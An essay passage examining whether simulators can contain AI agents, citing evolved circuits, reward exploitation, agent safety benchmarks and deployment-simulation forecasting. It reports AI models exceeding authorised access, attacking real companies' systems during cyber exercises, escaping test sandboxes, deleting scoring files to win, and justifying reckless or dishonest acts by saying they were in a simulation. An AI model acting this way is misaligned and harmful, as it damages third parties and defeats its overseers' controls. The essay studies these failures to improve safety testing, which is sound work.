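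Power cuts are easy to foresee. Koopman suggests a full rehearsal in San Francisco, like the emergency exercises that US airports must hold every three years. In those exercises, volunteers play the injured and real ambulances collect them. Such a drill is also a simulation, but it uses real telephones, hospitals and roads, so it can expose a wrong phone number that nobody thought to check.

### What disasters leave out

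In all four cases, somebody had thought of the missing element or could easily have done so. The planners of Castle Bravo had discussed fallout from the stratosphere, the aviation rules mentioned multiple alerts, and power cuts and pedestrians under cars are easy to foresee. These cases are therefore poor examples of unknown unknowns. They suggest that designers often leave out a danger because they consider it unimportant or outside the scope of a test, rather than because they failed to foresee it, which is the problem sceptics usually emphasise.

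Hindsight makes this look simpler than it was, because advice to model every danger that anyone had mentioned would have been hard to follow. Before the 1952 bomb test, scientists held a special meeting about whether the explosion might cause a tsunami, and two air force reports examined whether dust from such bombs could cool the Earth. Kunkle and Ristvet also describe a dispute over whether a bomb could start a typhoon. None of these things happened, and the danger that did hurt people was another on the planners' list, which they had considered academic.

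The choice of cases is also biased, because people investigate and remember disasters but don't write reports on the accidents that simulation prevented. Suppose a simulator faces 10,000 hazards, of which 100 are severe and the rest minor, and misses 5 percent of each type. It misses 495 minor hazards and 5 severe ones. If only severe accidents lead to public investigations, people will hear only about the 5, and the simulator will seem to miss only severe hazards, even though it misses minor ones at the same rate.

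The four cases prove that careful modelling can miss disasters, but they can't show how often this happens or whether modelling is more likely to miss severe failures than minor ones. To estimate either, researchers need a record that includes uneventful trips.

### Waymo's crash record

The most relevant record of this kind is the one Waymo cited in reply to its critics. Over 127 million miles, its cars had a tenth as many serious crashes as human drivers would have had. Real roads include every hazard that Waymo's simulator lacks, so the total includes any crashes those hazards caused. If the simulator were failing to catch many serious crashes of the ordinary kind, and nothing else were preventing them, they should appear in this record. It is better evidence than any collection of disasters, and it favours the view that the remaining accidents are manageable.

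The 127-million-mile record is weaker evidence about the rarest and worst crashes. In his NASA talk, Koopman uses one critical accident per 100 million miles as an example and recommends testing for three to ten times that distance. A car with exactly that accident rate would have about a 28 percent chance of driving 127 million miles without a critical accident. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is lower, a company would need about 300 million miles without one. Serious crashes as a group could therefore fall tenfold while the deadliest ones fell little or not at all.

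This record can't be credited to simulation alone, because Waymo's cars are also trained on real driving and have sensors that human drivers lack. Koopman describes today's robotaxi services as a combination of computer and human drivers, because remote staff help with situations the car can't handle alone. Those staff may prevent some of the accidents that the simulator missed. Isolating the effect of simulation would require comparing similar cars trained with and without it, and no company is likely to put a deliberately less prepared car on public roads.

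A rate of serious crashes also leaves out harm done without a collision. Hundreds of cars could block a city's streets without raising the rate, so the power cut could leave Waymo's figures unchanged even if it had delayed an ambulance.

A mileage total can exaggerate how much experience a fleet has of emergencies that affect all its cars together. A thousand cars that stall in the same power cut provide evidence about only one power cut. For citywide emergencies, the useful measure is the number of power cuts, floods and earthquakes the fleet has been through. Koopman sees the December power cut as a warning of what could happen in San Francisco's next major earthquake.

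## Whether agents find effects that the simulator leaves out

The Castle Bravo bomb produced fallout that its planners' calculations missed, but nobody had designed it to do so. A learning agent, by contrast, compares many ways of acting and keeps those that score best in its simulator. It may therefore keep a policy because the policy is good or because the simulator is wrong about it.

People disagree about how much it matters when a simulator leaves out an effect. Some think the agent will rarely encounter the omission, since a simulated house without outlets still contains plenty of ordinary floor. Others think that optimisation, which repeatedly adjusts a policy to raise its score, pushes the agent towards the omission. Much depends on whether the omission raises the scores of the policies it affects.

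### Why the highest score is too high

Suppose designers use a simulator to compare 1,000 policies that are all worth exactly 0 in the real world. Each simulated score contains a random error from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average score will be close to 0, but the designers keep the policy with the highest score, which will appear to be worth about 3.2. The winner would appear to be worth about 0.85 if they compared three policies and about 4.9 if they compared a million, so the exaggeration grows slowly as they compare more policies.

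The highest score in a simulator overstates, on average, what any policy can really achieve, even if the simulator's errors cancel out for each policy. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same effect in robotics and prove that it never makes the highest score too low on average. The truly best policy's score is right on average, and the highest score is at least as high and often higher.

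The example is extreme because the policies' scores differ only by luck. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that the overestimate shrinks as the true values of the options lie further apart. If the true values of the 1,000 policies had a standard deviation of 3, the winner would score just over 10 and be worth just over 9, which is slightly less than the designers expected but still very good.

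An omission usually produces a consistent error, which can matter much more than a random one. Suppose the simulated scores of 1,000 policies vary normally with a standard deviation of 1, except that 10 of the policies gain an extra 3 points by relying on something the simulator gets wrong. A random pick would be one of those 10 only 1 percent of the time, but the policy with the highest score would be one of them about 98 percent of the time.

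This happens only because the omission raises the scores of the 10 policies. If it left their scores unchanged, they would win 1 percent of the time, as the more relaxed view implies. But precautions usually lower a policy's score. The mopping robot, for example, scored lower in the simulator by keeping away from the wall.

Muratore and colleagues reduce the bias by training in many versions of the simulator, which differ in properties such as mass and friction. A policy that depends on the quirks of one version does badly in the others, and the expected bias falls as the number of versions grows. Their algorithm estimates how far the policy has overfitted and stops training when the estimate is low enough. It produced controllers for two balancing devices that worked on real hardware without further training. However, the theory assumes that the real device comes from the same distribution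 as the simulated ones, so it doesn't cover a mechanism that every version leaves out.

### Exploiting a learned simulator

*RENEW* (2026) defines model exploitation as a policy scoring well by using transitions that a learned simulator gets wrong. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which the player dodges fireballs, then trained an agent inside the imitation. In some runs, the agent moved in a way that made fireballs disappear after the monsters had fired them, which is impossible in the real game.

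*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a shorter account of the same work, describes a worse case. One version of the learned game got stuck in a condition in which no fireballs ever formed. Agents trained in it usually achieved the perfect score of 2,100, but they did worse than a random agent in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such policies usually lead to states unlike those in the training data, and that the model is least reliable in those states.

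*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a simulator exploitable if one policy is better than another in the simulator but worse in the world. It proves that, for sufficiently large sets of policies, practically every imperfect simulator is exploitable. The exceptions are simulators in which all policies rank exactly as they do in the world, or in which all policies are equally good.

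The theorem proves that a reversal exists, but not that training will lead to it or that it will do much harm. The two policies could differ by a fraction of a point, and both could be too poor to use. The paper therefore also defines a relaxed version with a tolerance for error, and uses Lobel and Parr's bound to calculate how far ahead an agent can plan before exploitation becomes possible.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that short plans are safer. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares predicted and actual rewards for an agent that learns to swing up a jointed pendulum, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The differences were small, probably because the agent plans only a short way ahead and replans at every step. But the pendulum was itself a physics simulation, and nothing in the task was catastrophic.

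Designers can also look for exploitation by testing several policies in both the simulator and the world. According to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a correlation near 1 between the two sets of scores predicts that policies will transfer well, while one near 0 indicates that the agent exploited the simulator. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) recommends collecting more real data wherever this happens and retraining the model. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) adjusts the simulator to improve the policy's real performance, because more accurate predictions don't always produce a better policy. All of these methods require running the policy in the world, so they are suitable only when a robot's mistakes do little harm, such as dropping an object rather than starting a fire.

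### Errors in simulated physics

The largest collection of examples comes from digital evolution, in which a program copies the best members of a population with random changes, tests the copies and repeats the process thousands of times. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of experiments that surprised the people running them.

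In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks and rewarded them for swimming. His simulator calculated motion in small steps, and fast movements made errors accumulate. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the errors pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. When Sims rewarded jumping instead, some creatures evolved to knock two of their own corners together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air.

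Cheney and colleagues used a simulator that saved computing time by taking larger time steps for creatures with fewer cells. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells. With larger steps, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected it and pushed them out again. Being pushed out gave the creatures extra energy, and they drifted along by vibrating.

William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. Their search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their model to forbid this, but ended the collaboration after the next search produced a result that violated a different physical law.

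These mistakes would mostly be harmless outside the simulator, since a real twitching creature would simply fail to swim. A more worrying case came in 1997, when Robert Feldt was evolving a controller for the cable system that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The search quickly found controllers with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. These controllers applied so much force that its value became too large for the program to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot in the runs where the stress was greatest.

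Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often exploitation happens. It may also make exploitation seem easier to notice than it is. Feldt became suspicious because the results were too good, and a creature that vibrates instead of walking is easy to spot. A policy that gained a modest advantage from a small error in friction would look like an ordinary success, so nobody would write it up.

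The same stories also support the view that simulators reveal problems. After Sims corrected his simulator, his creatures evolved realistic ways of moving. Lehman and colleagues call this "unintended debugging", and Feldt's experience led to research on using evolution to find faults in software. An agent that exploits an error shows its designers where the error is if they watch its behavior and don't just read its score.

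### Circuits that used more than their wiring

A simulator can also leave out something in the world that an agent could use. A side channel is a route by which an agent's actions have effects that the designers' model leaves out. The best-documented examples come from two experiments in which researchers evolved electronic circuits on real hardware.

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a chip whose connections a computer could rearrange. He wanted a circuit that would distinguish tones of 1 and 10 kilohertz by outputting 0 volts for one and 5 volts for the other. The circuit could use only 100 of the chip's cells, in a square, and no clock. Each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the waves the circuit had to measure, and many people thought the task was impossible.

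A string of 1,800 bits described each circuit. Thompson started with 50 random strings, loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second tones and measured the output. For each new generation, the program kept the best circuit and bred the other 49 from the more successful ones. The best of the original circuits produced a constant 5 volts whatever the tone. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked perfectly. The experiment took two to three weeks.

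Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. He traced every connected path that could lead to the output, which ruled out about half of the cells and wires. He also ran a program that fixed the cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each fixed if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of these had no connected path to the output. Fixing one of them severely damaged the circuit's performance, although its signal didn't go anywhere. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

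A simulator of the chip's logic would have included every cell and wire but not these influences, so it would have predicted that removing the disconnected cells would make no difference.

The circuit was less fragile than retellings sometimes suggest. Thompson reported that it worked perfectly over a range of 10°C, the same range it had been exposed to during evolution, and made occasional errors when he heated it with a light bulb or opened the windows on a cold evening. Lehman and colleagues write that it worked only in the laboratory's specific temperature conditions. On a different part of the chip, its score fell by about 7 percent, but another member of the final population came within 0.1 percent of perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

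Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes a similar attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal of its own. The target was 25 kilohertz, and the hardware was a board with ten transistors and a grid of programmable switches. Oscillation is very unlikely to arise by chance, so the researchers also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was just noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 percent of the target frequency.

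Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily, by picking up radio signals from nearby computers and amplifying them. The signals were stable enough over each 2-millisecond test to earn a good score. The tracks of the printed circuit board served as an aerial, connected to a switch that was open and so should have had no effect. If someone moved a hand close to the circuit, the output voltage rose.

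Even the successful oscillators depended on their surroundings. Some used the oscilloscope that was measuring them as a route to ground and failed when the researchers unplugged it. Others stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on another bench. The researchers also built a simulation with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit, but the simulated circuits didn't oscillate. After learning that the oscilloscope mattered, they simulated it as a resistance and reproduced its effect.

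Bird and Layzell conclude that it is practically impossible to simulate the evolution of a genuinely new sensor. A programmer has to specify how each part of the environment affects each component, and will include only what seems relevant. Most people simulating a ten-transistor oscillator, for example, would leave out the computers across the room.

These experiments are strong evidence that a search can find effects its designers overlooked, but weaker evidence about agents trained in simulators, because the circuits evolved on real hardware. If Thompson had used a logic simulator, it would not have included the hidden influences, and no circuit could have evolved to depend on them. The danger of an agent finding such effects is greater if it continues to learn after release, but it also exists during simulated practice, because a simulator always runs on a real computer.

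### Effects on the computer that runs the simulation

Lehman (2019) points out in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* that most simulated worlds for evolving robots contain little besides walls and the objects needed for the task. A robot in such a world has nothing important to damage there, but a program can also affect files, memory and other programs on the computer.

Two of the stories collected by Lehman and colleagues involve this kind of effect. In a 1997 student tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, one evolved player won many games by making a move extremely far away. Its opponents' programs tried to enlarge their record of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. In another experiment, researchers evolved repairs to faulty software and scored each candidate by comparing its output with the correct answers, stored in files. One candidate deleted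 the files, and the scoring program then gave every candidate perfect marks.

The tournament's rules covered moves on a board, and the repair experiment's rules covered output. Neither set of designers had considered what a move or a program could do to the machine. "Contain" can also mean keeping effects inside the simulator, and a simulator can fail to do that even if it represents its own small world perfectly.

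### Practice attacks on real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four failures of this kind. Before Anthropic releases its Claude language models, it tests how well they can attack computer systems. Some of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve secret information. Anthropic told the models in these exercises that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the real internet.

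The four incidents involved four models and seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, which 15 real systems installed, and then entered a security company's database. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped once it concluded that the system was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems, after it was unable to abandon its task.

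The designers had assumed that the test environment was sealed, and they based several other decisions on this assumption. They ran the models without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks because they wanted to measure everything the models could do. They also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack, which would hardly matter if every system within reach were fictional. Anthropic acknowledged in its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that exercises with only fictional targets may appear low-risk because nothing inside them is real.

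Nobody noticed the incidents while they were happening. The earliest took place in January 2026, and Anthropic began looking only in late July, after another company had disclosed an incident. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents. The two affected organisations that it could reach at the time hadn't detected anything. In August, while preparing records for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic found a group of runs that its search had missed, which included the fourth incident.

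Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

### Whether the setup was to blame

Defenders of simulation can reply that these were configuration faults, not limits of simulators. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the models had internet access because of how the environment was set up. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. Making the fictional company more realistic would not have prevented them.

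This reply is correct about the remedy. It also shows how the incidents differ from the missing outlets, because engineers can check isolation without imagining every possible accident. But the designers' model includes the claim that actions have no effect outside the exercise, just as Thompson's included the wiring diagram. The diagram showed the wires correctly but was wrong about which cells could influence the output. Anthropic's designers were wrong about which computers the models could reach, and more work on the fictional network would not have revealed the mistake.

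The configuration reply also doesn't explain why the models used the connection. Opus 4.7 and the research model turned to outside systems after failing to reach their intended targets. No training took place during these runs, so selection for simulator error can't be the direct cause. But a long search for anything that advances a task has a similar effect, because it favours outside systems when nothing inside the exercise works.

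It is hard to say how often an agent with an open connection would do this. There were seven such runs among hundreds of millions of records, but most of those records came from systems that were working as intended and had no accidental connection to use. To estimate the rate, we would need to know how many runs had both an open connection and a blocked task, and Anthropic doesn't give that number.

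An accidentally open connection doesn't explain two other incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access, so correct configuration would not have prevented them.

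Anthropic has become less satisfied with the configuration explanation. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. By September, it had concluded that the models were also reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the incident.

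Training in simulations may have contributed to this. Many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are simulated, and the company suggests that the models may therefore tend to assume they are in a simulation when unsure. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified a reckless or dishonest action by saying, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic didn't find that this habit grew during training, and it has not identified a single cause of the later behaviour.

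## Whether open-ended domains can be simulated well enough

A simulator for a language-model agent contains files, messages, websites and accounts instead of floors and walls. The agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that do things like send an email or delete a file. The simulator's designers have no physics engine to compute the effects of these calls, so they have to decide what each call returns and what else it changes.

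### Why email is harder to simulate than a bucket

A physics engine applies the same small, fixed set of rules to every object, so a designer who adds a bucket to a simulated house only has to specify things like its shape, mass and friction. No such rules cover email. The result of a message depends on who reads it, what they already know and what they decide to do. Money raises the same difficulty, because an order's effect on the price depends on how other people respond to it.

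Code follows exact rules, but each program has its own. Suppose an office agent deletes a mailing list that looks unused. The payroll program sends its error warnings to that list, so the next time a payment run fails, nobody sees the warning and the staff go unpaid. A simulator could model mailing lists perfectly and still omit this accident, which depends on a rule in the payroll program.

An open-ended domain, such as the internet or an economy, is one whose relevant states and actions nobody can list in advance. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) contrast the environments where language-model agents practice with older simulators, which had predefined states and actions and fixed rules for how states change. They also report that researchers have established ways to check whether such an environment works correctly, but have done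 much less to study how closely it matches what it simulates.

Software has one advantage over physics, because a copy of a program has all the program's rules, including those that nobody wrote down, while a simulated bucket is only a description of a bucket. An engineer who copied the office's whole computer system, including payroll, could reproduce the lost warning without knowing that the two programs were connected. The copy would still leave out the employees, the bank and other companies' computers.

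### Three ways to build a practice world

The simplest practice world is a hand-built sandbox, where programmers write a small imitation of each tool. An imitation delete command might remove one name from a table and return "success". AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, uses 104 synthetic tools (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*). Such tools are easy to run repeatedly, but they have only the consequences their programmers wrote into them.

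Designers can also run real software in a container, which isolates it from the rest of the computer. If the agent deletes a file there, any program in the container that needs the file will fail as it would outside. OpenAgentSafety, a set of 356 test tasks, gives agents a real command line, browser and messaging program in a container. But designers still have to invent the people the agent exchanges messages with. They also have to make sure the isolation works, and it failed in Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises.

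An LLM-simulated environment is a practice world in which a language model generates the response to each of the agent's actions. The designers describe a tool, and the model generates what the tool would probably return. Like the learned simulators for robots and cars, the model may have learned regularities that its users never thought about. For example, its training data probably includes descriptions of payroll programs that send warnings by email. But the model would have to apply that information when the agent deletes the list.

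Language models can write the test scenarios too. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) divided agents' possible failures into 16 kinds, and human experts wrote seven scenarios for each. A language model expanded each set into 100 candidates, and the researchers kept 60 of them. Together with the experts' scenarios, this made 1,072. In one, a user presses an agent to close a building permit although the fire-safety inspection is still unresolved. On average, the 12 agents tested behaved unsafely in 47.1 percent of runs.

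Generating scenarios produces many more variations on the listed dangers, but each scenario still belongs to one of the 16 kinds. One of the two measures of harm counts only calls to tools that the designers had marked as unsafe. For the other, a language model reads the whole run but judges it by criteria written for that scenario. Other damage that an agent caused along the way could therefore go unscored.

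### ToolEmu's realistic failures

ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early success for rough simulation. They had GPT-4 imitate 311 tools and ran agents through 144 test cases. Li, Fung and colleagues estimated the time needed at about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours for a real sandbox. Human reviewers judged that 68.8 percent of the failures ToolEmu found were realistic. So a language model could expose many mistakes that an agent might make with real tools, even without running those tools.

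The other 31.2 percent were false alarms. The figure measures only false alarms, so it doesn't show how many real failures the emulator missed. Suppose an emulator reports 100 different failures and 69 of them are realistic. It has found most of the possible failures if the real tools could produce 80, but it has missed more than 90 percent if they could produce 1,000. The reviewers would give it the same score in both cases because they see only the failures it reported.

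To find out what an emulator misses, researchers would have to run the same agents on the same tasks with real tools, as the LAAS researchers did when they compared simulated and real fields for the weeding robot. A more limited check is to test whether a language model can predict the results of steps whose true results are already known.

### Predicting what a tool call changes

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) made this check. An agent worked through 191 small software environments, such as a system for managing investment funds, while an ordinary program carried out each tool call and recorded every change. The researchers then gave 400 of these steps, from 167 environments, to seven language models.

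For each step, a model received the complete state of the environment, the tool call and the tool's source code. It had to predict the reply the agent would see and list every change to the stored data. The resulting state counted as correct only if it matched the real one exactly.

The models were almost perfect on steps that change nothing, such as looking up a record or making a request that the tool rejects. On steps that do change something, they predicted the new state correctly only 10 to 23 percent of the time.

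| Changes made by the step | Steps tested | New state predicted correctly, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99–100% |
| 1 | 25 | 36–72% |
| 2 | 25 | 8–28% |
| 3 | 50 | 24–36% |
| 4 | 50 | 6–30% |
| 5 | 50 | 0–4% |
| 6 | 50 | 0–8% |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 4–28% |

The partial recovery in the last row comes from repetitive steps. Blocking ten consecutive dates in a rental calendar makes ten changes, but they all follow the same pattern.

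The researchers deliberately chose many complicated steps, so the overall figure of 10 to 23 percent does not estimate how often a simulator would go wrong in ordinary use. Two thirds of the state-changing steps make between three and six changes. But the models were helped by being given the current state. In many LLM-simulated environments, the model has to work out the state from the conversation so far, so an early mistake can affect everything after it.

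The test also covers only tools whose code is available, and designers who have the code can usually run it instead of having a language model predict the result. They need a language model most for things they can't run, such as another company's service or a colleague's reaction. Liu, Hui and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to environments with unwritten rules.

### The right reply and the wrong state

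One of the 400 steps calls a tool named verify_otp, which checks a one-time passcode like those banks send to phones. When the real program accepted the code, it made five changes: it set a flag for successful verification, stored the time, updated the record of attempts, marked the code as used and updated the session.

Six of the seven models predicted the visible reply exactly, but none predicted the correct state. The seventh, GPT-5.4, predicted no state changes and also got the reply wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 each got the same three changes right but missed the verification flag and the time. An agent practising in a simulation run by one of these three would read that the code had been accepted, while the stored data still lacked the flag. A later tool that checked the flag might then reject the user, and the agent would have no way to know why.

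Qwen3.5 came closest, listing all five changes but giving a time 34 seconds later than the real one. This hardly seems a failure, since the program reads the time from a clock that the model has no access to. For six of the models, the paper reports that values like this appear in 23 to 28 percent of the failed steps that make three or more changes. Even if all those failures counted as correct, the six models would have got only 30 to 42 percent of the steps with three or more changes right.

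The more serious errors involved side effects. In another step, a customer returns a piece of equipment, and the program updates four fields and adds an entry to a log. DeepSeek gave the right reply but left out one field and the log entry. Four other models gave the equipment a plausible status that appears nowhere in the code. Among failed steps that had at least three changes and included new records, models left out new records in 68 to 79 percent. The lost payroll warning is this kind of accident, because it comes from an effect that the agent's request doesn't mention.

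For four of the models, between 50 and 64 percent of these failures came with a perfectly correct reply. Neither the agent nor an engineer who read only the replies would see anything wrong. If a wrong state hides damage, an agent in training can learn that a harmful action is safe, as the mopping robot did with outlets.

The models also invented obstacles. When a tool call submitted three valid wildlife sightings to a database, three models rejected them for "invalid" latitudes such as 38.75, although 38.75 is a real latitude and the code has no rule against it. DeepSeek rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart.

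Letting the models reason before answering helped the weakest one, DeepSeek, most. Its score on steps that change something rose from 10 to 19 percent, while the best score rose only from 23 to just under 25 percent. Liu, Hui and colleagues also trained a much smaller model for this task, and it got about 27 percent of these steps right. Newer models than the seven tested are now available and may do better.

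### Realistic tests and unsafe behaviour

If a crude simulation leaves out some consequences of an agent's actions, the agent may look safer in it than it is. Li, Fung and colleagues looked for this pattern in 40 safety benchmarks for agents. They classified 34 as sandboxed, four as containerised, one as simulated by a language model and one as live, meaning that agents used real websites or services. They report that the more realistic benchmarks find more unsafe behaviour.

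The main example compares OpenAgentSafety, which runs real software in containers, with ToolEmu, which uses a simulated world. In OpenAgentSafety, agents behaved unsafely in 50 to 86 percent of the tasks that gave them an opportunity to, even when the user's request was harmless. In ToolEmu, the figure was 23.9 percent.

A possible explanation is what WASP, a test that uses live websites, calls "security by incompetence". An agent that can't work out how to send a file to an attacker will pass a safety test without having learned any caution. A capable agent can also pass without caution if the sandbox has only a few simple tools, because it has less opportunity to do harm.

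However, the comparison between ToolEmu and OpenAgentSafety is weak evidence for this. The two tests used different tasks and language models, and ToolEmu's models date from 2023. The 23.9 percent is also the rate for ToolEmu's safest agent, so comparing it with the whole range for OpenAgentSafety exaggerates the difference.

In their own experiment, Li, Fung and colleagues ran 12 models through four sets of tests and found almost no agreement about which were safest. GPT-5.4 completed only 4 percent of the harmful requests in AgentHarm, but it followed the attacker's instructions every time in AgentDojo, which hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model in AgentHarm, at 74 percent, and the safest in AgentDojo, at 40 percent. The tests measure different dangers, so their rankings might still differ in a more realistic sandbox.

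The same experiment allows a fairer comparison, between InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which both hide malicious instructions in what the agent reads. Li, Fung and colleagues class InjecAgent as sandboxed and AgentDojo as containerised. Ten of the 12 models never followed the attacker in InjecAgent, while every model did so at least 40 percent of the time in AgentDojo. Because the models and the type of danger are the same, this is better evidence that realism matters. But the attacks and tasks still differ, and AgentDojo's may simply be harder to resist. A proper test would give the same agents the same tasks in a rough simulation and a realistic one.

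### Test worlds made from real conversations

Designers can copy requests from real use instead of imagining what people will ask. Researchers at OpenAI described an early version of this idea in December 2025. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, developed it into a method for forecasting how a new model will behave.

The researchers take a conversation between a user and an existing model, with information that identifies the user removed. They cut it off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next answer. Automated graders check the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed and count how often each known kind occurs. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers run the same graders on its real conversations and compare the results with their forecast.

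The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. In that period, OpenAI found only one significant new kind in ChatGPT, which it calls calculator hacking. Starting with GPT-5.1, the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

In the research paper, Williams and colleagues applied deployment simulation to GPT-5.1 after its release and concluded that the method would have revealed calculator hacking beforehand. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), is less careful in one place, where it states that the method "was able to surface calculator hacking before release".

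This is still evidence that a simulator can contain a problem its builders did not foresee, because the calculator hacking appeared without anyone having to write a scenario for it. But it is a single example of a common and fairly harmless behaviour, and the researchers already knew about the behaviour when they ran the test. They describe it as limited evidence.

### How accurate the forecasts were

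The researchers finalized their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before they looked at how it was behaving. Across three models, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7.

The forecasts also usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly. The researchers compared them with OpenAI's existing tests, which reuse prompts that have made earlier models misbehave. Among the kinds of forbidden content that both methods covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, and the existing tests in seven.

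For GPT-5.4, a forecast that simply assumed the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the previous one was about as accurate as the simulation. The simulation was better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average. Its advantage was larger where the rate changed a lot, but developers can't know in advance where that will be.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which the method would have discovered in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues separated the possible causes and found that most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real systems, rather than from changes in what users asked. They suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate the answers, which differed from the software that runs ChatGPT.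 They have since fixed this.

Rare catastrophes are a harder problem. According to OpenAI, the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs in one conversation in 10 million, a simulation of a million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of including one. A service handling 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily.

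Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to cause trouble, then correcting for the extra ones. If they replayed a risky type of conversation 100 times as often as it really occurs, they would count each failure in it as a hundredth of a failure. This would make rare failures easier to measure, but somebody has to know which conversations are risky, so it helps least with dangers that nobody has thought of.

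### Replaying work that uses tools

Unlike a chatbot's text-only answer, an agent's answer may involve hundreds of tool calls. OpenAI can't replay these with real tools, because an untested model might delete files or leak information during the test. It also can't rely only on the tools' recorded replies, because the new model may do something the old one never tried.

The researchers therefore combined a language model with pieces of the real world. They took about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's programming agent, and had GPT-5.4 simulate the agent's tools. They gave it the original record, examples of real tool outputs, read-only access to network services, and a copy of the code as it was when the employee was working on it. If a command didn't need the network or other outside systems, the simulator could run it on the copy and return the actual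 result.

This avoids much of the difficulty that EnvSimBench exposed, because the copied files record what has changed, so the language model doesn't have to keep track of it. But it works only for the parts of the world that somebody can copy. In the office example, the copy would need to include the payroll program as well as the mailing lists.

The researchers tested realism by showing another version of GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same work and asking which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time without the extra help and 49.5 percent with all of it, about the same as guessing. But this test measures whether a simulation looks right, and in EnvSimBench many replies were exactly right even though the simulated state was wrong. A more reassuring result is that when the researchers simulated GPT-5.4's own work, its rates of misbehaviour were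 close to the real ones.

OpenAI also used this method before releasing GPT-5.5. In simulations of employees' programming work, the model misbehaved more often than GPT-5.4 in most categories. OpenAI later reported that, in tests of programming work, GPT-5.6 had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. Both findings concern how often models misbehave, which is useful to know before a release, but neither revealed a new kind of danger like calculator hacking.

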